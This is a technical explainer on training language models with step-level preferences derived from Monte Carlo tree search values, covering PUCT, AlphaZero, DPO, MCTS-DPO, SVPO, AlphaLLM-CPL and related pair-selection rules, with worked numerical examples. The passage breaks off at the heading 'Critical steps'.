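# Training a language model on step-level preferences taken from search-tree values

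## What is a search tree over reasoning steps, and what can a policy learn from it?

A language model writes its solution to a mathematics problem one line at a time, and at each line it could have written something else. A search tree over reasoning steps records those alternatives. The root is the question, and each branch is a possible next line, with an estimate of how likely it is to lead to the right answer. The usual way to build such a tree is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which DeepMind's AlphaGo used when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

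The tree can be used to find a better answer to the question at hand or to provide training data. In 2024, two groups took pairs of alternative next lines from such trees and trained models of about seven billion parameters to prefer the line with the higher estimate. Xie, Goyal and colleagues described MCTS-DPO in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, and Chen, Liao and colleagues described SVPO in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*. Whether the search is worth the computation is still in dispute. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that training with tree search can bring only modest gains over methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which sample a group of whole solutions to each question without building a tree.

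### Prefixes, steps and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn from reward which actions to take. A step is one unit of reasoning, which the search treats as a single action. The length of a step is a design choice; the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) typically uses one sentence. The prefix is the question together with all the steps written so far, and it corresponds to the position in a board game. Adding a step to a prefix gives the next prefix, without an opponent's move or a chance event in between. Two steps that continue the same prefix are siblings. The policy is the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step.

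Chen and colleagues give a reward only at the end of a solution, 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and −1 otherwise. This reward is the tree's only source of information about earlier steps, and values carry it back to them. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) gives the standard definitions. The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a prefix $s$ is the mean reward from following the policy $\pi$ after $s$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking step $a$ after $s$ and then following $\pi$. With rewards of 1 and −1, a prefix from which the policy finishes correctly three times in four has a value of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

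Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a language model, because that would mean averaging over every continuation it might write. The Q-value in a search tree is therefore an estimate, often based on very few samples.

### One round of the search

MCTS works in rounds, which the literature calls simulations. A round begins with selection. Starting at the root, the search walks down the existing tree, and at each prefix it takes the step with the highest score under a rule called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

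$$a^* = \arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right]$$

The first term is the average result of the step so far. With this term alone, the search would keep choosing whichever step happened to do well first, so the second term adds a bonus for exploration. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability the policy gave the step before any search. $N(s,a)$ is the visit count, the number of times the search has passed through the step. It is in the denominator, so the bonus shrinks with each visit. The square root grows with the total visits to all the sibling steps, so the bonus for a neglected step slowly rises until the step is competitive again. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of the bonus relative to Q. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the rule at first favors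 actions with a high prior and few visits, and in the long run favors those with a high Q-value.

Reasoning steps need an adjustment here that Go moves don't, because a step's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one by one. A long step therefore gets a tiny prior however good it is. Chen and colleagues use the average token probability instead. Xie and colleagues penalize length further, dividing the step's probability by a power of its length to discourage overlong chains of reasoning.

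When the walk reaches a leaf, a prefix with no steps below it yet, the search expands it. A chess program can list every legal move, but no such list exists for reasoning steps, so the policy samples a handful of candidates. Chen and colleagues sample at a raised temperature, typically between 0.6 and 1, to make the candidates differ. If the policy never samples a good step, that step never enters the tree, and further search can't give it a value.

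The next step is to evaluate the new prefix with a rollout, a value model, or both. In a rollout, a model called the completer, often the policy itself, continues the solution from the prefix to a final answer, and a checker marks the answer. A value model is a network that reads the prefix and estimates its value directly, which saves writing out the solution but requires training the network first. The early versions of AlphaGo combined both methods, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, dropped rollouts. Xie and colleagues run rollouts to the end of the solution and add the policy's own confidence that the working so far is correct. Chen and colleagues stop after a single step and set the leaf's value to 0 if that step does not finish the solution.

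The last phase, backup, carries the result $v$ from the leaf to the root. For every step on the path,

$$N \leftarrow N+1, \qquad Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{v-Q}{N},$$

which keeps Q equal to the mean of all results from rounds that went through the step. This is the form Chen and colleagues use. Xie and colleagues add a reward for the step itself to the discounted value of the prefix it leads to, and compute that value as an average of the Q-values below it, weighted by visits.

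Suppose a prefix has two candidate steps, A with a prior of 0.5 and B with a prior of 0.3, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. The search has gone through A eight times, with five right answers and three wrong, so A's Q-value is 0.25. It has never tried B, whose Q-value starts at 0. A scores 0.25 + 0.5 × √8/9, about 0.41, and B scores 0.3 × √8, about 0.85, so the search takes B. The rollout ends in a wrong answer. B now has one visit and a Q-value of −1, so its score drops to −0.55 and the next round goes back to A. If the search stopped there, the tree would rate B far below A because of one failed completion.

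### What AlphaZero took from its trees

The idea of training a policy on its own search is older than its use in language models. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules, is the model that later work looks back to. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave one neural network two outputs, or heads: a vector $p$ of move probabilities and a single number $v$ that predicts the result of the game. In each position the program ran 800 simulations and turned the visit counts at the root into a probability distribution over moves, here written $\hat\pi$. Once the game had ended with a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1, training adjusted the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

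$$l = (z-v)^2 - \hat\pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term trains the value head to predict the game's result, the second trains the policy to match its move probabilities to each move's share of visits, and the third keeps the weights small. The tree's Q-values are not in the loss, though they guided which moves the search visited.

A move collects many visits only if its Q-value stays good through repeated trials, so visit counts carry information about a move's strength. In the board game Hex, Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the single move the search had chosen and another to match the whole distribution of visits. The networks had similar error rates in predicting the search's move, 47.0% and 47.7% respectively, but the one trained on visits played 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. (With a 200-point Elo gap, the stronger side wins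 about three games in four.) Their explanation is that visit counts split almost evenly between moves of similar strength, so the network is penalized little for confusing those moves and can be more accurate where mistakes matter more.

Training on search trees has given policies much of the strength of search without making search redundant. After training on more data, the Hex network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, which used no neural network. AlphaGo Zero's search did use one, and a wide gap remained between the full program and its network alone. Silver and colleagues rated the program with search at 5,185 Elo and the network alone, playing the most probable move, at 3,055.

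Visit counts are a less suitable target for language models. Grill and colleagues, in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), proved that the visit distribution approximates the policy that maximizes expected Q while staying close to the prior. They also argued that the approximation is poor when there are few simulations. Small visit counts can express only coarse probabilities, and a promising action found late needs many more visits before the counts reflect it. In a search over reasoning steps, every simulation requires generating text, sometimes a whole solution, so it is hard to match the number of simulations AlphaZero uses.

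Search can also treat different wordings of the same reasoning as separate strategies. Zhang and colleagues show a tree in which two branches make the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation in different words. The search had visited one branch eight times and the other once. They prove, in a simplified setting, that if every inferior option has $m$ equivalent wordings, counting them separately multiplies the long-run loss from exploration by $m$.

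### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

MCTS-DPO and SVPO ask less of the tree than AlphaZero did. They need to know only which of two steps is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the training method that turns such judgements into a change of policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human judgements of whole responses, where the usual practice had been to fit a separate reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. The loss rests on one ratio, $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$: the probability that the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives a response $y$ to the prompt $x$, divided by the probability that a second model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives it. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, the loss is

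$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The second model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the reference model, normally a fixed copy of the policy as it stood before this training began. The loss depends on how far the policy has moved each response up or down relative to the reference, and not on how probable the response is outright.

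The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. At the start the two models agree, so both ratios are 1 and the loss for each pair is log 2, about 0.693. If the policy then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, and to 0.405 with $\beta$ at 0.5. With a smaller $\beta$, the push towards further change therefore fades more slowly as the policy moves away from the reference.

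The need for pairs comes out of the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the standard objective of high reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference. Its best policy has a known form, and solving that form for the reward $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\rho(y) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the same ratio as in the loss, with the best policy in place of $\pi_\theta$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to $x$, which makes it infeasible to compute. But DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ appears in both rewards, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It would not cancel if the training data had only a single scored response to $x$.

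In step-level DPO, the prefix takes the place of the prompt, and the two responses are sibling steps. The derivation requires siblings because steps after different prefixes would introduce two different $Z$ terms that don't cancel. The tree's Q-values replace human judgments. The AlphaGo Zero paper mentions a precedent, an earlier family of methods that ran many rollouts for each action and then trained a policy to classify the action with the best average result as positive and all the others as negative.

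### Four things to train on

One tree can supply at least four kinds of lesson.

- Training on visit counts keeps the search's graded preference over all the sibling steps at a prefix, and throws away the Q-values except in so far as they steered the visits.
- Best-path training keeps the highest-valued complete solution as a text to imitate, and throws away every rejected step and every number.
- Training on pairs of sibling steps keeps a direct contrast between a better and a worse continuation, and throws away the size of the difference along with any siblings left out of the pairs.
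- Training on the whole search trace keeps the dead ends and the returns from them in the order they happened, and throws away the counts and values unless the text spells them out.

A single method can combine several of these. Chen and colleagues collected 56,000 complete correct solutions from the same trees as their preference pairs, and they also trained a small value head on the Q-values. The list is not exhaustive. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward for a question from each step's Q-value and use the remainder as the signal for reinforcement learning. Large differences in value therefore count for more than small ones, unlike in the standard DPO loss.

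Two questions matter most for training on pairs. The first is what happens when the values are wrong. In the invented case, step B may have been the better step, and a pair built from that tree would then train the policy against it. The second is whether a policy gains more from many small comparisons between next steps than from written traces of the full search, including its wrong turns.

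## How are preferred and dispreferred steps chosen from the tree?

A search tree contains many more comparisons than anyone trains on. Five sibling steps can form ten pairs, and the tree may hold such a group after every expanded prefix. Each method needs a rule for choosing pairs, and the choice of rule can change what the model learns from the same tree.

Suppose a search has gone 20 times through a prefix with three sibling steps:

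| Step | Visits | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.62 |
| B | 5 | 0.70 |
| C | 3 | −0.10 |

B has the highest average result, but the search went through A more than twice as often. The averages combine whether answers were right or wrong with a model's confidence, so they can take values that three or five answers alone couldn't produce.

### One pair at each depth

MCTS-DPO compares the best sibling with the worst. Its Q-values start from a score for each prefix,

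$$R(s) = \mathcal{O}(s) + \mathcal{C}(s).$$

$\mathcal{O}(s)$ is 1 if the solution has ended in the right answer, −1 if it has ended in a wrong one, and 0 if it is unfinished. $\mathcal{C}(s)$ is the policy's confidence in the working so far. To measure it, Xie and colleagues show the policy the question and the working, ask whether the working is heading in the right direction, and record the probability the policy gives to the option "correct". The reward for a step is the change in score it brings, $r(s,a) = R(s') - R(s)$, where $s'$ is the prefix after the step. Written out, the backup rule is

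$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s') = \frac{\sum_b N(s',b)\,Q(s',b)}{\sum_b N(s',b)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

Suppose one step raises the policy's confidence from 0.6 to 0.8, and the next and last step gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.9. The first step's own reward is 0.2, and the last step's is 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1. With $\gamma$ at 1, the first step's Q-value is 1.3, which is the final score of 1.9 minus the starting score of 0.6. The middle confidence of 0.8 cancels out, as intermediate confidences do along any complete path. Without discounting, siblings therefore differ only in the average score of the endings they lead to. With $\gamma$ below 1, the intermediate confidences also affect the Q-value.

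Xie and colleagues ran this search on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They limited steps to 64 tokens and trees to a depth of four. The policy generated five candidates for the first step and three for each later one, and the search ran five rounds per step. With five rounds and five candidates, each first step gets one visit on average, so many Q-values in these trees are based on far fewer visits than A's 12.

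The method takes one pair at each depth. Several prefixes at that depth may have children, so it must first choose a parent. Xie and colleagues multiply each prefix's visit count by the range of visit counts among its children, and take the prefix with the highest product. This favors prefixes that the search visited often and whose children received uneven numbers of visits. The prefix above A, B and C scores 20 × (12 − 3) = 180. A prefix with 15 visits divided equally among three children would score 0, however far apart the children's Q-values were.

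Among the children of the chosen parent, the step with the highest Q-value becomes the preferred one and the step with the lowest becomes the dispreferred one. In the example, B is preferred over C. A isn't in any pair, although the search spent most of its effort there. A tree of depth four yields at most four pairs, and Xie and colleagues collect them only along paths that end in a correct answer.

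Search values can separate two steps that the policy considers about equally likely. In one of their published trees, for a question about balancing the equation for burning methane, the policy gave two candidates for the last step probabilities of 0.380 and 0.388. After the search, the first had a Q-value of 0.71 and the second −0.45, so the pair trains the policy towards the step it had given a slightly lower probability.

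### Preferring steps that reached a right answer

SVPO uses the final answers more directly. A step's Q-value is the average score of the rounds that go through it, where a round scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 if it stops at an unfinished solution. If ten rounds go through a step and six stop at unfinished solutions, three at right answers and one at a wrong answer, the Q-value is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. The four finished rounds alone would give 0.5. Early steps have more unfinished solutions below them, so their values tend to stay closer to 0.

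Chen and colleagues write in their main text that, of two steps following the same prefix, the one with the larger Q-value is preferred. The algorithm in their appendix is more specific.

1. It marks every step on a path that ends in the right answer as correct.
2. Starting at the root, it takes the correct child with the highest Q-value as the preferred step.
3. It draws the dispreferred side at random from steps without the mark. The settings call for two siblings of the preferred step, one "cousin" (a step at the same depth after a different prefix) and one finished wrong solution of a different length.
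4. It moves down to the preferred step and repeats the procedure until the solution ends.

This gives about four negative examples for each positive one. The Q-value affects only the choice of preferred step. A step can also be unmarked because the search never followed it to an answer. In the example, suppose A and B have both led to right answers. B is then the preferred step, and A can't be dispreferred. If C has never led to a right answer, the algorithm pairs B with C. If any of C's three visits led to a right answer, C is marked too and these siblings produce no pair.

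Half of the negatives are cousins of the preferred step, so they follow a different prefix. Chen and colleagues therefore write both sides of each pair as partial solutions that begin at the question. The question is then the common prompt, and the $Z$ terms of the DPO derivation still cancel. Between siblings, the shared steps also cancel, so the comparison comes down to the last step. Cousins may diverge at the first step, in which case the loss covers every step from there on and no longer isolates one decision. Chen and colleagues include cousins because their value head must rank steps that follow different prefixes when it guides step-level beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends the most promising.

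Each tree allows five children per prefix, a depth of eight and up to 60 rounds. For each question, the search builds new trees until it has four complete correct solutions or has built ten trees. A question gives no pairs if no tree contains a wrong alternative, or if the policy never finds a right answer, which leaves no correct step to prefer. The pairs therefore come from questions the policy gets right only some of the time.

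### Every pair with a wide enough gap

A third method, AlphaLLM-CPL, keeps more comparisons at each prefix. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS*, decided against pairing children that led to right answers with children that led to wrong ones, for two reasons. Many steps in a tree never reach an answer, so the rule would throw away useful pairs. A step can also lead to a right or wrong answer by luck, since the continuation is a random sample.

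A value network trained on the GSM8K training set estimates how promising a partial solution is. Its estimates guide the search, and backup averages them into Q-values. The method keeps every pair of siblings whose Q-values differ by more than a margin $\tau$. With a margin of 0.5, the example gives two pairs: A over C, with a gap of 0.72, and B over C, with a gap of 0.80. The gap between A and B is 0.08, so the method leaves that pair unranked.

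Wang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1. If their values were on the same scale as those in the example, this setting would eliminate all three comparisons. They justify trusting the network by reporting that its Q-values are well calibrated, meaning that the values match how good the partial solutions are.

They also build pairs of complete solutions with the same margin, and the two solutions in a pair may share only the question. For the base model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, trees for about 10,000 synthetic questions produced 47,000 step pairs and 59,000 whole-solution pairs, or roughly five and six per question. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (2026) likewise keeps pairs of whole solutions from a tree only if their scores differ by a minimum amount.

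Later methods have mixed these rules. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds trees of sentences describing an image and backs up values in the same way as MCTS-DPO. It pairs each step on the best complete path with that step's worst sibling, but only if the gap in Q reaches a threshold. In the example, A would be preferred to C if the best path went through A, and B would be preferred to C if it went through B. The method also adds one pair of whole descriptions, with the highest cumulative Q-value preferred to the lowest.

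### Why the rules disagree

AlphaZero's training on visit counts would give yet another result in this example. It would train the policy towards probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for C, making A the most likely choice.

| Rule | What it takes from A, B and C | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Q against lowest (Xie and colleagues) | B over C | The extreme averages are reliable, however few visits they have |
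| Best correct step against unmarked steps (Chen and colleagues) | B over C if C never led to a right answer, otherwise nothing | A step that has not yet led to a right answer is worse than one that has |
| Every gap above 0.5 (Wang and colleagues) | A over C and B over C | A wide gap reflects a real difference, and a gap means the same at every prefix |
| Visit counts (AlphaZero) | A 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.15 | The search has run long enough for visits to follow the values |

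Visit counts lag behind changes in Q. A may have received its 12 visits because the policy gave it a high prior, or because B's first results were poor. Suppose the three priors are equal and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. Under the PUCT rule, A now scores 0.73 and B scores 0.95, so the search visits B next. If both averages stayed the same, B would receive the next 20 visits in a row. The search would then be twice as long, and visit-count training would agree with the Q-values, favoring B with a weight of 25/40, or about 0.63.

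B's average might change, though. One more visit ending in a score of −1 would lower it from 0.70 to 0.42. The highest-against-lowest pair would then change from B over C to A over C. The margin rule would keep both of its pairs, because B would still be 0.52 above C.

The two rules also behave differently when siblings are about equally good. With Q-values of 0.62, 0.65 and 0.70, highest-against-lowest still produces a pair, whereas a margin rule produces none. But a fixed margin probably takes more pairs from late steps than from early ones. The policy has little chance to recover from a mistake near the end, so sibling values there differ widely, whereas it can often still reach the answer after a weak first step.

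### How long a step is and how many siblings it has

Anyone who builds such a tree must also decide where each step ends. Longer steps make the tree shallower, so searching it takes less compute, but comparing two long steps makes it harder to tell which part of the text was at fault. In SVPO, a step consists of written analysis, code and the code's output. Chen and colleagues note that GSM8K problems usually take only one such step, which leaves few separate steps to compare.

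*Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of step size in AlphaLLM, the search that AlphaLLM-CPL builds on. If each step is a single token, the number of possible sequences grows too fast for a deep search. Using whole sentences makes the tree smaller, but is inflexible where a small change of wording matters or an idea takes several sentences. AlphaLLM therefore uses "options", stretches of text from a few tokens to several sentences long, and a separate termination function decides where each one stops.

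The number of siblings presents a similar trade-off. If there are too few, the tree may contain no good alternative to compare, but if there are too many, each gets hardly any visits. Xie and colleagues generate more candidates for the first step than for later ones. On multiple-choice science and commonsense questions, using four candidates for the first step and two for each later step gave higher accuracy than using three throughout on five of seven test sets. The largest gain was on the harder ARC science questions, 76.4% against 74.7%. Using three throughout could produce a larger tree, but not many more training pairs, because pairs come only from paths that reach the right answer.

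Tian and colleagues let the number of children vary from prefix to prefix. They define the importance of a prefix as the largest difference between its own value and the value of any child. They define the error as the average difference in value between a newly sampled step and the nearest existing child. They prove that if the children's values are uniformly distributed, this error is at most the importance divided by $m-1$, where $m$ is the number of children. The example prefix has a visit-weighted value of 0.53, and C lies 0.63 below it, so it would need five children to guarantee an error of at most 0.2. A prefix whose children all lay within 0.1 of its own value would need only two.

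### Near-duplicates and limits on pairs

If the tree held two wordings of B whose Q-values differed by luck in their continuations, say 0.70 and 0.10, a rule based on Q could pair them, and the policy would learn to prefer one wording to the other. Duplicates also take up places that different ideas could have filled.

Xie and colleagues merge identical steps into one node. Tian and colleagues merge a new step into an existing group of siblings if it is nearly the same, as measured by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) or judged by a language model. Chen, Yang and colleagues convert the candidate sentences into vectors that represent their meaning and discard any that are too similar. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) instead rewards variety. Its method trains on trees by reinforcement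 learning rather than on pairs, and adds each branch's average distance in meaning from its siblings to the training signal.

The policy's earlier training also affects how varied the tree is. Xie and colleagues show two trees for the same GSM8K question, one from a policy after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and one after three epochs. The one-epoch tree had more paths to the right answer and more branches alongside them, so there were more possible comparisons.

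Limiting the number of pairs stops a few trees with many branches from dominating the training set. Five siblings at each of eight depths would give 80 pairs along a single path. Many of these would share a step, and an error in that step's value would affect every pair containing it. MCTS-DPO avoids this by taking one pair per depth. *MASPRM* (2025), which trains a reward model for systems of several cooperating language models, defines its data as all sibling pairs with unequal values, but in practice takes at most eight from each tree. AlphaLLM-CPL uses a margin instead of a fixed limit, and Wang and colleagues order the training so that the pairs from one question don't all come together.

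### Reference solutions in the tree

All three methods need the correct final answer, and Xie and colleagues sometimes also use a reference solution. On tasks where the initial policy does poorly, such as MATH, they add the reference solution's steps to the candidates sampled from the policy, so good steps can enter the tree even if the policy never samples them. In their comparison, the accuracy of the training signals rose from 81.2% to 97.9% with reference solutions.

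MCTS-DPO also includes a reference answer in the prompt used to measure the policy's confidence. The AUC of this confidence score is the chance that a randomly chosen right solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On MATH, the AUC was 76.6% with the reference answer and 48.1% without it, slightly worse than guessing. On GSM8K, removing the reference answer lowered the AUC from 74.7% to 62.0%. The "self-evaluation" is therefore largely a comparison with a known answer, at least on hard problems.

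Reference steps improve the labels, but the preferred step may then be one the policy would hardly ever have generated. Xie and colleagues found in a theoretical analysis that the ideal pair would combine a sample from the best possible policy with one from the current policy, which supports using reference steps. When Chen, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on image descriptions by a stronger model, it made more mistakes about which objects were in the picture, and adding more of these descriptions made it worse. This is a reason for caution, but the experiment used plain imitation rather than preference pairs, so it is only indirect evidence about reference steps in a tree.

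### When there is no final answer to check

A program can't mark a long report or a story right or wrong, so *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the recipe to such texts by replacing the answer check with a judge. The policies had seven and eight billion parameters, and the judge was the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each step could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and the trees had a depth of four with four children per prefix. The judge rated each new step from 1 to 5 on seven principles of good writing, and the step's score was the average of these ratings.

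Long texts can contradict themselves, so the method also keeps a memory of facts. After the method chooses a step, the judge extracts the step's factual claims and discards any that conflict with its own knowledge. To choose the next step, the method goes through the candidates from the highest score down. It splits each into 128-word chunks, finds the chunks related to a stored fact, and has the judge check them for contradictions with that fact. The first candidate without a contradiction becomes the preferred step, and the method picks the dispreferred step at random from the others.

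With the Q-values in place of the judge's scores, this rule would make B the preferred step and either A or C the rejected step. If B contradicted an earlier passage, A would be the preferred step, and B could be the rejected one despite its higher score.

Even the best candidate may be poor. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, Ping and colleagues found that many of the preferred steps had low scores. If a preferred step scores 2.5 or less, the judge compares it with siblings that did better on particular principles and suggests improvements. The policy is given up to three of these suggestions and writes a new version, which replaces the preferred step in the training pair. The tree has no visits or value for the new version because it was not part of the search.

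The labels in LongDPO also mean something different from those in the mathematical methods. A Q-value in MCTS-DPO or SVPO depends on what happened after the step. LongDPO backs up scores to decide where to expand the tree, but it ranks the candidates for a pair by the judge's rating of each step in its context. It can therefore label a passage as preferred because it reads well, even if it leaves no good way to continue the text.

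If a checker can judge each step directly, preference pairs can be built without a tree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes step-level DPO for an agent that operates web pages, where a checker passes or fails every action. The method looks for two attempts that reached the same page with the same goal and then took different actions. If the goal calls for high priority and one attempt set the priority field to "High" while the other set it to "Low", the two actions form a pair, with "High" preferred. The shared page replaces the shared prefix, and the method needs no value estimates.

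## What does the policy learn from a pair of steps?

Once the pairs exist, training no longer needs the tree. From then on, the policy learns only from comparisons between two steps.

### Only the two steps count

A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a partial solution is the probability of its earlier steps times the probability of its last step given everything before it. Let $x$ be the question, $u$ the steps written so far, and $s$ the prefix made up of both. For a preferred step $a_w$ and a dispreferred sibling $a_l$,

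$$\frac{\pi_\theta(u,a_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(u,a_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(u\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}.$$

The earlier steps cancel in the reference model too. The DPO loss for a pair of siblings is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(h)\right], \qquad h = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w\mid s)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l\mid s)}.$$

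The cancellation continues into the steps themselves until their wording differs. If one sibling reads "The boxes hold 3 × 4 = 12 eggs" and the other "The boxes hold 3 × 4 = 14 eggs", everything through the equals sign cancels. The word "eggs" does not cancel, because its probability can differ after "12" and after "14".

A pair of sibling steps gives no direct signal about their shared prefix, so the loss neither penalizes nor rewards a mistake in an earlier step. Training on the pair can still change the probabilities of earlier steps, because the same weights produce every token.

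### The gradient and the role of β

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(h)$ with respect to $h$ is $-\sigma(-h)$, and the reference model is fixed, so

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_w\mid s) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred step and lowers that of its sibling. The factor $\sigma(-h)$ scales this update. Training starts with $h = 0$, so every pair has a factor of ½, whether the siblings' Q-values differed by 0.05 or by 1.5. The factor shrinks as the policy learns the preference, and grows towards 1 if the policy shifts towards the sibling instead.

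The $\beta$ in front scales the whole gradient, much as a learning rate does. The $\beta$ inside $h$ determines when the gradient fades. For $\sigma(-h)$ to drop from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio of the preferred step's probability to its sibling's must grow to $9^{1/\beta}$ times its value under the reference. That factor is 81 with $\beta$ at 0.5 and about 3.5 billion with $\beta$ at 0.1. Because a step's probability is a product over its tokens, the larger factor is only about 1.25 per token when spread evenly over two steps of 50 tokens each. But a token that already has a probability of 0.95 can't gain 25%, so much of the change has to come from making the dispreferred step less likely.

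If the same step is preferred every time a pair comes up, the loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so its gradient never reaches zero. Chen and colleagues counter this in SVPO by adding a term to the loss, the squared difference between $h$ and the value gap that their value head predicts for the two steps. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a predicted gap of 0.3, the term pulls the relative gain towards $e^{3}$, or about 20. Removing the term lowered the policy's accuracy on all four of their test sets, by 0.9 to 2.1 points.

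They also tested whether the policy had learned to judge steps in general. They built new trees for 200 test questions from each of GSM8K and MATH, and checked how often the policy's own log-ratios ranked two sibling steps in the same order as the Q-values. Agreement was very high on the training pairs but poor on the new ones, which they attribute to overfitting. The separate value head was more stable.

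### The link to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, argue that DPO on suitable step pairs amounts to a known form of reinforcement learning. Their argument uses the advantage of a step, which is its Q-value minus the value of the prefix it follows:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

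A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so $V(s)$ is the chance of finishing correctly from $s$. A step that raises this chance from 0.6 to 0.9 has an advantage of 0.3, and an arithmetic mistake that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1 has an advantage of −0.5. Sibling steps share $V(s)$, so the difference between their advantages equals the difference between their Q-values.

Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning trains the policy to imitate samples from the reference policy, giving each step a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage:

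$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_i \log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,\exp\!\big(A(s_i,a_i)/\beta\big)\right].$$

The equivalence assumes that the prefix and both candidate steps are sampled from the reference policy. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the advantage as the reward, so step $a_1$ beats step $a_2$ with probability $\sigma(A(s,a_1)-A(s,a_2))$.

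1. At a given prefix, take the objective that DPO starts from, with the advantage as the reward. Its best policy is $\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}/Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. At the same prefix, the weighted imitation objective is a sum of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over all steps, each with the weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$. Such a sum is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, which gives $\pi^*$ again.
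3. DPO recovers the best policy for whatever reward generated its labels. The advantage generated them here, so DPO also leads to $\pi^*$.

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and two sibling steps have advantages that differ by 0.3, $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of the better step over the worse one by $e^{3}$, about 20. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the factor is 1.8.

The theorem concerns the optimum of the two objectives and depends on the labels being drawn at random. The better step wins only 57% of comparisons when the gap is 0.3, and 73% when the gap is 1, the largest possible. The policy learns the size of the gap from these frequencies. MCTS-DPO and SVPO don't draw labels at random, so a gap of 0.05 produces the same label as a gap of 1, and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

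Setlur and colleagues' experiments also depart from the theorem. For each question, they sample eight wrong solutions and estimate the Q-value of every step with rollouts. They cut each solution off after the first step with the lowest Q-value and pair this fragment with a complete correct solution. The two texts may differ from the first line onward, so the comparison covers much more than one decision. Their claim of an eight-fold gain in data efficiency is based on this version.

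### Critical steps

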